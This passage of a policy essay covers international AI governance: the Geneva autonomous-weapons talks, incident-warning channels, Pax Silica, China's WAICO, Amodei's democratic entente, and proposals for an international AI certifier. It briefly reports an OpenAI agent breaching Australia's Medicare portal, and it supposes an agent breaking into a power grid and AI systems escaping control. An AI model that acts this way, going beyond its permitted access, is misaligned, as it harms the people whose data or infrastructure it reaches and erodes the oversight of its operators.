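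4. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted a version of the last text, under which states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

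Accounts differ on who was responsible for the collapse. Bot Mutiny's summary attributes it to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as well. Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both. He reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" on the last night and that both countries had weakened the text earlier, including the experts' report in September. Much of the bargaining was private, so the public depends on what delegates told reporters. The evidence is strongest for Russia's role in the final hours. The timing is still awkward for the United States, because Bessent announced the Shenzhen pledge on the Friday of the same week.

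Opponents of a treaty, whose motives are not only self-interest, point out that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses, and argue that a new ban might restrain only the armies that obey it. Supporters reply that existing law gives little guidance on how much a commander must know about how an autonomous weapon is likely to behave before launching it. For example, a commander who launches a drone for a six-hour flight cannot know who will be standing next to a targeted truck hours later.

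The treaty's record gives supporters little reason to wait. Its last ban on a weapon, blinding lasers, dates from 1995, and a later protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions. When the treaty's parties failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, a group of states negotiated a separate treaty in about a year. More than 160 countries joined, and the open trade in landmines almost stopped, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Five European countries near Russia have recently left because they want mines for their defence.

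Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or use the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 countries in the Assembly voted for further talks on these weapons and three voted against. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale. It could still stop its members from building or buying them and give campaigners in other countries a standard to cite.

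### Why a human role is hard to check

Inspectors can count missiles because they are large objects. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. But no one can count how many decisions about using weapons a person really makes.

Suppose Arden and Belmar promise that a human will approve every drone strike. Arden's drones send a picture to an operator and fire only if the operator presses a button. Belmar's drones also send a picture to an operator, but they fire after five seconds unless the operator objects. The two countries' aircraft and control rooms look identical. Belmar could also install software like Arden's before an inspection and switch back the next day.

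Belmar could offer to show Arden its code, but this would help Arden learn how to deceive or jam the drones. Arden also could not be sure that the code it saw was the code that Belmar would use in a war. Even a button that works as claimed may not help much if operators have so many strikes to approve that they start rubber-stamping them.

Records could solve part of the problem. Each time an operator approves a strike, the system could log the picture, the time and the decision. Belmar would keep the log secret but immediately give Arden its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. If a strike later caused a dispute, Belmar could hand over the log for Arden to recompute the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log since the strike, but not that a person had approved the strike, because software can also write "approved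 by operator". A neutral observer in the control room would provide better evidence, but few armies would allow one during a war.

The nuclear pledge is just as hard to inspect, but easier to believe. Leaders have a strong interest in deciding for themselves whether to start a nuclear war, since letting a machine decide would mean giving up their most important power. But an army that loses drones whenever the enemy jams its radio links has an incentive to let drones choose their own targets, because they then don't need the link.

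### What an unverified promise can do

A promise that nobody can check may still be useful if both sides want to keep it. In the assurance game between Arden and Belmar, each wants to be strict if the other is, and Arden should be strict if it is at least two-thirds confident that Belmar will be. If Arden is only 60% confident at first, a promise from Belmar could help, but how much it should raise Arden's confidence depends on how likely a dishonest government would be to make the same promise.

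If a Belmar that meant to be strict would promise with a probability of 90%, and one that meant to cheat would promise with a probability of 50%, Arden can work out its new confidence as follows:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.74 ≈ 73%

That is enough for Arden to be strict. But if a cheat would promise as readily as an honest government, Arden learns nothing from the promise and its confidence stays at 60%.

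A promise is therefore worth more when a government that planned to break it would be uncomfortable making it. A government that publishes a pledge in its own language, sends it to its officers and repeats it to its allies makes it easier for many people to embarrass it later if it breaks its word. By that measure, the Lima pledge is worth more than the Shenzhen one, which only an American official has described.

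A public pledge can also help people inside a government. An American senator could ask the Pentagon how a new weapon fits what Bessent announced, and an engineer who wants to keep an approval step could cite the pledge to a manager who wants to remove it. Pledges are more useful in this way where legislators and journalists can ask such questions without fear. A Chinese officer could raise a concern internally, but would have no independent newspaper to go to if her superiors ignored her. An unverified promise can therefore restrain a democracy more than its rival, which is one reason American officials should want verification as well.

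The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A promise about AI weapons could be broken in the same way if letting machines choose targets gives an army a decisive advantage. A government that relied on the promise could also be slow to prepare for the other side's breach.

Some agreements between rivals have worked without inspectors because each side could see what the other did. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other. American captains could tell at once if a Soviet ship cut across their bows, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. A similar agreement on AI could start with behaviour visible from outside, such as keeping uncrewed aircraft a certain distance from the other side's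 ships.

### How a warning of an AI incident would work

Countries that cannot verify each other's controls can at least agree to tell each other when the controls fail. There is a precedent in nuclear power. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Within months, governments negotiated a convention that requires a country to notify others without delay of an accident that could affect them, and that lists what the notice must contain.

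The public documents on the US–China channel contain nothing comparable. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In a speech a week before Shenzhen, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, within a dialogue meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

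In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Someone has to decide whether an event is worth reporting. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law would probably not require a report about an agent that enters a health portal without hurting anyone. Such an event might not have led to a warning through the US–China channel either, because, according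 to Stan, the American proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security.

A trigger based only on harm excludes near misses, which are often the best warning of more serious incidents. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks handle this better. A country must report an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Under a similar test for AI, the Medicare breach would probably have had to be reported, because it was unusual and crossed a border even though its effects were minor.

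A broad trigger can produce too many false alarms. Suppose companies record 1,000 odd events a year, of which ten are serious. If a rule flags nine of the ten and 5% of the other 990, officials will receive about 59 alerts, a manageable rate of roughly one a week, and about one in seven will be serious. If the rule flags half of the harmless events, officials will receive more than 500 alerts and may start to ignore them.

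California's AI incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, and New York's will go to New York officials. Neither law requires an American company to tell the country where the damage happened. Australia generally requires the organisation that holds personal data to report a breach, but an organisation cannot report a breach it has not noticed. The simplest solution is for the developer to inform both its own regulator and a designated contact in the affected country. Small countries would need a contact who is available at night.

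The US–China channel would not help Australia, since it connects only those two governments. China could even learn about a dangerous American model before Australia does. A channel also works only if both governments are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on July 20 and the incident had counted under both laws, New York's deadline would have been July 23 and California's August 4, both well before September.

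The extra 12 days give a company time to find out what happened, and early reports are often wrong, but an agent's mistake could happen again elsewhere in the meantime. California partly addresses this with a 24-hour limit if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models varies the limit with the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health or rights. Governments could also ask for a few lines at once and the full explanation later.

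Rival governments may have less than 72 hours to warn each other of an AI incident. For example, an American company's agent might accidentally break into a Chinese power company's control system. Officials in Beijing might see an intrusion from American servers and suspect the US government. A message that the company was shutting down an out-of-control agent would be useful only if it arrived before they retaliated.

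A government that receives a warning about an accidental attack by an AI agent might not believe it, because the sender could be passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. An apology alone therefore proves little. The warning would be more credible if it included the addresses the agent was using and how to lock it out, which an attacker would not want to reveal. But the recipient could also learn from those details how to attack others.

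Companies and governments are more willing to report failures if their reports stay private. A report may describe an unfixed security hole or reveal how capable an unreleased model is. California therefore exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the state must publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.

Secrecy also protects people who would rather not explain themselves. Until September, Australians could not ask whether the agent had seen their records, and their parliament could not ask why OpenAI had taken so long. If the US and Chinese governments keep every alert secret, their citizens may never learn how often AI systems escape control. Publishing the number and type of alerts after six months would reveal little that an attacker could use. American voters could then judge whether the companies and their regulators were doing their jobs, though Chinese citizens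 would have no election in which to act on the same figures.

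## Groups of states and conditions on access to AI

The United States and China can warn each other about AI accidents without handing over anything valuable. Governments that trust each other more can form a group and share chips, AI models, money or access to their markets. In return, members accept conditions, such as keeping sensitive technology from outsiders. A group can act faster than a conference open to every country, because its members choose each other. It can also enforce its conditions, because a member that breaks them may lose the benefits.

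A group of states can set conditions on access to AI only if it can withhold that access. Advanced chips can be withheld because few companies can make them and governments can require a licence for each export. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 allies buy American AI chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries, and blocked sales to China, Russia and others under arms embargoes. Poland, Portugal and Greece, all democracies and NATO members, were among the countries facing limits.

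The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Trump's own initiative, Pax Silica, a "volte-face" because it promises partners access to American technology and, as of March 2026, had attached no licensing requirements.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica on December 12, 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Australia's Department of Industry published the text they signed as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The seven governments planned to cooperate on everything from refining minerals to building frontier models, and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They would also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, but they did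 not define a trusted partner. The declaration refers to fair market practices but not to elections, human rights or human oversight.

Ten more partners signed on to Pax Silica around a second summit in Washington on June 25–26, 2026, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. Italy joined in July. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, lists 25 signatories in August.

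The money on offer is modest. The news agency IANS reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) that the United States had committed $50 million in foreign assistance. Kazakhstan is planning a data centre complex that would cost 200 times as much, $10 billion.

Some of the American money will go to Pax Pass, a system for tracking shipments of chips, minerals and other AI supplies. It starts with a pilot in Panama's ports. Exporters would attach digital credentials showing where a cargo came from, so customs officers could clear it faster. Bean points out in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the same data could help enforce export controls. The system would therefore both benefit members and help the United States check that they are keeping to its conditions.

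Bean, of the research institute ORF America, supports Pax Silica but acknowledges that it has produced few tangible results. He lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. He argues in its favour that Washington can make a separate deal with each partner based on what that partner contributes. This flexibility also makes it hard for partners to bargain together.

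At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on AI policy, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories favour a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and want to explore exporting their AI technology jointly. They list their shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". The rule of law is a democratic value, but courts can reliably enforce contracts for investors without protecting dissidents. This statement also does not mention human oversight. According to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

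The obligations may become more demanding. In November 2026 the original seven governments plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

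### Whether members have to be democracies

The 24 signatories after the June summit were 23 countries and the EU. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries each year on political rights and civil liberties, and the table uses the ratings in its 2025 report.

| Rating | Number | Pax Silica countries |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 16 | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, South Korea, Sweden, the United States |
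| Partly free | 4 | El Salvador, India, the Philippines, Singapore |
| Not free | 3 | Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates |

About 30% of the countries were therefore not fully free. Indexes differ on borderline cases, and V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, rates India more harshly, as an electoral autocracy. But no major index would classify Qatar or the United Arab Emirates as a democracy. Being a democracy is also not enough for membership, since Canada, which Freedom House rates higher than the United States, had not signed.

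What the members can supply explains the list better. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Kazakhstan has critical minerals, the Gulf states have cheap energy and a lot of capital, and Panama has the canal. Security also matters, because the project aims to reduce reliance on China. Although the EU promotes democracy in much of its foreign policy, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) emphasised secure supply chains, coordination among "trusted allies and partners" and business opportunities.

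A supply-chain group that includes undemocratic countries is not dishonest in itself. Governments have long bought minerals and oil from such countries, and a supply chain made up only of democracies might have serious gaps. But it is misleading for politicians or companies to call such a group an alliance of democracies. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) used similar language when it described the United States as building "an alliance of wealthy democracies".

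### Trusted partners and the models that disappeared

The leaders of the G7 are all elected, but they were divided over access to American AI when they met at Évian, France, on June 15–17, 2026. Three days before the summit, the US government had issued the export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* observes that the order did not distinguish between adversaries and allies. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, asked for wider access to Mythos so that Europeans could find weaknesses in their power, water and hospital networks before attackers did.

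The idea of "trusted partners" came out of this dispute. According to Al Majalla, the United States would give selected countries or companies access to its most advanced models if they accepted conditions of use and oversight that it considered adequate. The magazine called this a compromise, while The Next Web said the leaders were still discussing it. Nobody had announced who the partners were or how a country could qualify.

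This plan gives oversight to the American government. Suppose a French grid operator gets access to Mythos to search its network for security holes. American officials might require the operator to name the engineers who use the model, keep logs, and report any attempt to use it for attacks. These precautions are sensible for a model that can break into computers, but the logs would also list weaknesses in France's power grid. The French regulator might have no right to test or correct the model, and French voters could not remove the American officials who set the conditions.

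The order lasted 19 days, until July 1, and was in force during the Pax Silica summit. Germany and the Netherlands therefore joined a group that promised trusted partners access to AI when their own companies could not use two of the best American models. Australia, Britain and Japan lost access even though they had been members for six months. The declaration did not help them, because it was not binding and contained only a promise to "endeavor".

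The US government had a reason to act quickly if it believed the models endangered national security. A blanket ban is also easier to enforce than a selective one, since a company cannot always tell where its users are. But an ally would care little whether the next order was justified if its hospitals lost their software the same day.

Several allies had started to reduce their dependence before the order. On June 3 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for the technology that keeps its hospitals running (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*). Canada and Germany had formed a "Sovereign Tech Alliance", and the Canadian AI company Cohere had announced that it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. The EU is also paying for its own large computing centres, which will still need advanced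 chips. Al Majalla expects these chips to come mostly from American companies such as Nvidia or from Asian factories, so Europe may remain just as dependent on American chips even if it comes to rely less on American models.

A better agreement would also put conditions on the supplier. The United States could promise to explain any suspension, limit it to the dangerous function where possible, and let allied experts examine the evidence. It could hardly promise a month's notice in every case, because attackers could keep using the model during that month. But it could give hospitals and power companies time to switch when a suspension results from an ordinary policy change rather than an emergency.

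### China's alternative in Shanghai

China used the dispute to promote its own offer. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes its main purpose as helping developing countries get the skills and infrastructure to use AI. At the conference that opened the next day, Xi Jinping announced cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He also promised 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world, so most ministries that want trained staff will have to find them elsewhere.

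China argues that AI should not belong to one country or a few rich ones. Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as Semafor reported, and urged others to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". On this view, the United States calls access a security matter to keep its lead, which harms poorer countries. China also says each country should choose its own rules, under its principle of "respecting diverse governance models", so governments can join without having to explain their elections or courts.

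This argument was effective two weeks after Fable and Mythos came back. Many Chinese models are open, so users abroad can run them on their own computers, and Beijing cannot switch off a copy running in Nairobi. The people running it can retrain it and test it as often as they like. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, has pointed out that they can also change its content restrictions. If they have engineers who can do this work, they have more control over the whole system than a customer who rents a closed American model.

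Semafor found many officials in Geneva wary of Chinese models because the developers had not disclosed their training data and the models can favour Beijing's position on sensitive subjects. In one security test, an assistant built on a Chinese model gave answers that reflected China's views on Taiwan's chip industry. A ministry can retrain a model to remove this kind of bias, but only if it has noticed the bias.

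China may also restrict access. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Chinese laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. If Beijing did impose limits, users abroad would keep the versions they had downloaded but might not get better ones. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners outside China, so Beijing may have little computing power to spare for others.

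The phrase "diverse governance models" protects governments more than people. A developing country could use it to keep a traditional way of settling disputes that outsiders do not understand, but a government could also use it to defend tracking its opponents with AI. Graylin and colleagues name ten founding members of WAICO besides China. Freedom House's 2025 report rated one of these eleven countries free (Brazil), three partly free and seven not free. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica requires its members to be democracies, although Pax Silica has far more democratic members.

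It is less clear what members of WAICO must accept, since Graylin and colleagues were still waiting for its first substantive work programme. The US State Department told Semafor that such Chinese offers lead to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and poor technical standards. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, noted that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She found this offer more attractive than most, but wanted a broader range of countries to sign up before taking it seriously.

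Graylin believes that China intends WAICO as a rival to Western-led institutions, but that WAICO's actual programme closely matches the UN's aims for developing countries. He therefore recommends that democracies seek observer status and take part in technical work instead of boycotting the organisation. This seems sensible where the work is training engineers or comparing tests. It would be riskier if observers gave respectability to standards for surveillance or censorship that they had no power to change.

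### The argument that democracies should lead first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for a group that really would depend on democracy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He proposed an "entente" of democracies, which would work in three stages:

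1. The democracies secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from adversaries. This gives them a clear lead, even if it is temporary.
2. They use AI to gain military superiority, and offer its benefits to other countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.
3. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too would do better to take the deal than to keep competing.

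Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China but said more about the dangers of democracies misusing AI. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. At Évian, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set international rules. The Next Web reported that Canada agreed.

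The argument is strong on the content of rules. The G20 principles, which China accepted, left "democratic values" vague. Democracies that wrote rules first could be more specific, for example by giving a person refused a loan the right to appeal to an independent court. If they also controlled the best models, they could make this right a condition of access to them, which would give other governments a practical reason to agree.

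One objection is that trying to get ahead speeds up the race. In the assurance game between Arden and Belmar, if Arden announced that it was seeking military superiority, Belmar's confidence could fall below the two-thirds it needs to stay strict, and Belmar would then relax its controls to catch up. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, that developers are closer to building AI that surpasses people than to knowing how to control it. In that case neither side would win the race, because whichever side finished first could not control what it had built.

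Supporters answer that China is competing anyway, and that a lead gives laboratories time to be cautious. If a laboratory in the coalition is 12 months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, it can spend four months testing a new model and still be eight months ahead. With a three-month lead, the same tests would leave it a month behind. This is a good answer as long as the laboratory uses its lead for testing. But if another American company is only two weeks behind, the laboratory has almost no time to test before that company catches up, however far behind its Chinese competitors are.

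The size of the lead that export controls can create is also uncertain. Graylin's contacts estimate that chips from Huawei, China's main supplier, are about two generations behind the leading international ones. He concludes that the controls impose a real burden, but that Chinese companies have learned to work around them, so further tightening would achieve less. Several of his contacts also claimed that when computing power is scarce, laboratories have less of it for safety tests. People who want to buy more chips have an interest in making this claim, but it could still be true.

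Even the June statement, with 35 signatories, leaves out more than 150 members of the United Nations, most of them poor. Under Amodei's plan, the coalition is meant to grow by sharing AI with other countries. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in less than eight months, but without requiring members to be democracies. If it had been limited to countries that Freedom House rates as free, it would have had 16 country members after the June summit instead of 23, and would have lost India, which has more people than all the others combined. Requiring democracy will make a coalition smaller, and the requirement will be hard to maintain if the coalition also wants minerals, money and ports.

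Critics also suspect that appeals to democracy serve commercial interests. A coalition that blocks Chinese chips and models would help American companies sell theirs, and Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic. In his 2026 essay, he named large data centres in undemocratic countries as a danger, yet Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Al Majalla notes that large companies can afford strict testing more easily than small competitors, so rules they help write may protect them as well as the public.

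A policy can be right even if somebody profits from it, as vaccine makers do from vaccination. Amodei's warnings about surveillance do not become false because he sells AI, and his company, Anthropic, lost business when the US government treated its models as a security risk. A coalition's motives can fairly be judged by what it refuses. Its democratic language would be easier to believe if it turned down a rich government as a customer because that government jails its critics. Pax Silica has published no condition that would lead it to do so.

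### Countries that deal with both sides

Many governments would rather not choose between the American and Chinese groups. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, reported in October that Kazakhstan was still the only country in both. Kazakhstan has minerals to offer and needs technology it cannot make. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, its main Kazakh-language models build on models published by Meta, and China supplies other parts of its digital infrastructure.

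Other countries have less formal ties to both groups. Brazil signed a digital partnership with the EU on June 11, and a European commissioner said that day that Brazil "shares very much the same values as the European Union". Five weeks later, Brazil joined WAICO. Indonesia also joined WAICO, although Bean reports that the United States is considering Indonesia for the second phase of Pax Pass. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans. Tanzania is now developing its own AI model, and the head of its technology commission told Semafor that start-ups will be able to build on it with American or Chinese models.

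A simple calculation shows why this can be good policy. Suppose an American model is worth $100 million a year to a country's ministries, and a Chinese open model that they run themselves is worth $70 million. If the American model suddenly becomes unavailable, the disruption costs $200 million. Keeping the Chinese model ready as a backup costs $10 million a year and reduces the damage to $40 million. Let p be the chance of a cut-off in any year. The average yearly values, in millions of dollars, are:

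- American model alone: 100 − 200p
- American model with a backup: 90 − 40p
- Chinese model alone: 70

The country does best with the American model alone if p is below about 6%, with both models if p is between about 6% and 50%, and with the Chinese model alone if p is above 50%. Before June 2026, many governments may have thought p was close to zero. After the order against Anthropic, a careful official could easily put it at 10%, which would make a backup worth paying for.

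The United States has considered making countries choose between Pax Silica and rival initiatives. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The letter warned that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed American official said "you can't have it both ways". China's embassy responded that politicising technology serves nobody. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first.

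The draft concerned membership of organisations and contained no request that countries stop using Chinese models. If Washington did make that request, the country in the example could no longer keep a backup. It would choose the American model only if it thought the risk of a cut-off was below 15%, and would otherwise choose the Chinese one. An ultimatum therefore works best for a supplier that its partners consider reliable, and the June order made the United States look less reliable.

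The United States would still have strong leverage over Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer was late because it had to wait for an American export licence, and the planned $10 billion complex is supposed to run 100,000 advanced chips, including Nvidia's newest. China could not easily replace those chips. But if Kazakhstan left WAICO to get them, its citizens would have no more say over AI than before.

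## Proposals for an international certifier or agency

An international certifier would judge countries by how they regulate AI, whereas Pax Silica and WAICO choose members for their resources or their politics. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check whether a country's AI law meets a common minimum and whether the country enforces it. Countries that passed would restrict trade in AI with those that failed. The proposal is called jurisdictional certification because the IAIO would certify a country, or jurisdiction, whereas the recognition of product tests concerns a single product.

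No such body exists. Proposals for one, and for much stronger agencies, became more topical in 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies asked for ways to slow AI development.

### How jurisdictional certification would work

The IAIO would write the minimum together with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues would start with threats to public safety, where they expect governments to agree most easily, and leave matters such as privacy to each country. As an example, they suggest that every country should require licences for

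- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros),
- companies that train models on a large scale, and
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent them to unlicensed developers.

Each country could choose its own agency and penalties, and could set stricter rules.

Countries would also have to agree on who runs the organisation. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. The United States or China might not join without reserved seats, but the seats could also let them write minimum standards that suit their own companies.

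The IAIO's auditors would examine a country's regulator, not its laboratories. They would read the law and check whether the regulator can enforce it, perhaps by asking how many engineers it employs and whether it has ever refused a licence. Only American officials, for example, would inspect American laboratories. This protects trade secrets, since an international inspector who learned how a leading laboratory trains its models could tell a rival. But it also means trusting governments to be strict with their own most valuable companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, pointed out that people might not believe a safety notice in a lift if the building's owner had done the inspection. A country without enough engineers could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies directly.

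Certification would let a country's companies sell AI, and goods made with it, in other certified countries. It would also be a condition for buying advanced chips from them, though exporters could add conditions of their own. In the stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each hopes another will take on the burden. With the restrictions already in law, they would apply by default, and a government that didn't want to impose them would have to change its law.

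The plan depends on large markets taking part. Suppose a country earns €1 billion a year from AI exports and would have to spend €300 million a year to meet the minimum standards. If certified countries buy 20% of its exports, it would lose €200 million a year by staying out, so it stays out, but if they buy 50%, it would lose €500 million, so it joins. The certifier would therefore need several big markets from the start, and if one of them left, smaller members might follow.

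### Lessons from planes, ships and banks

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering.

| Body | What its auditors check | What can follow a bad result |
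|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Governments' aviation laws, staff and resources | ICAO publishes the result, and other countries may ban flights |
| IMO | How governments carry out shipping rules | Other countries' ports may delay or detain ships |
| FATF | Financial crime laws and whether they work | FATF lists the country, and banks abroad check its transactions more closely |

None of these bodies can itself punish a country. ICAO, which does not audit airlines or airports, publishes its safety findings and flags serious dangers that a government is slow to fix. The US aviation regulator can then bar that country's airlines. The IMO (2025) likewise leaves enforcement to the countries where ships are registered and the countries whose ports they visit.

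These methods work well in aviation because a plane has to land somewhere, and everyone can see which country it belongs to. AI is much harder to stop at a border. A toy company in a certified country could use a model from an uncertified one to design a toy, and a customs officer could not tell by looking at the toy. An import ban would work against a company that openly sells AI services but would do little to stop downloads of open models. Restricting exports is more promising because chips are physical goods.

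The IMO's audit cycle would also be too slow for AI. The IMO made its audits mandatory in 2016 and has now completed the first round, covering 168 countries, or 94% of its members. The next round starts in July 2027. An audit of a country's AI rules in 2016 would have taken place six years before ChatGPT was released. An AI certifier would need to update its standards and repeat its audits far more often.

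The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most useful model for human oversight because it assesses whether countries' laws work in practice, using 11 intended outcomes. Countries that promise to fix serious weaknesses go on its "grey list" and are monitored until they do. Algeria and Namibia left the list in June 2026 after inspectors visited. The FATF puts the worst cases on its "black list" and calls for closer checks on them, and sometimes countermeasures. An AI auditor could similarly test how many planted errors a benefits agency's reviewers catch, instead of relying on a law that requires reviewers to be able to catch errors.

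The effect of these bodies is less clear. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they acknowledge that money laundering itself is hard to measure. They also note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried several thousand times as many passengers. Much of that improvement must have come from better aircraft rather than from ICAO.

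### What governments would give up

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, would require governments to let foreign inspectors into laboratories and data centres. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any action there. Those five countries are also exempt from the inspections that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires of its other members. An AI agency that copied this exemption would inspect Brazil but not the United States or China. Without the exemption, both countries would have to give AI inspectors more access than the treaty makes them give nuclear inspectors.

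Another proposal is a joint research body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It could study safety problems that companies neglect because there is no profit in solving them. Governments would contribute only money and some researchers' time, and no single country could stop the others from going ahead. A more ambitious version would take over the development of the most powerful models, so that laboratories no longer had to race. Member governments would then have to stop their own companies from competing with it and agree on who controls the models. Neither version would check AI development outside the joint body.

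ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names, is one precedent for the loose network that Kerry and colleagues prefer. A US government agency originally appointed its board, but the United States later gave up this role and the board became accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet". A small office could coordinate an AI network in a similar way, for example by keeping track of which institute is testing which model. Governments would give up almost nothing and no country would have a veto, but a government could ignore any request from the coordinator that it disliked.

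The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that

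- bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations,
- approves and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴,
- keeps any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities, and
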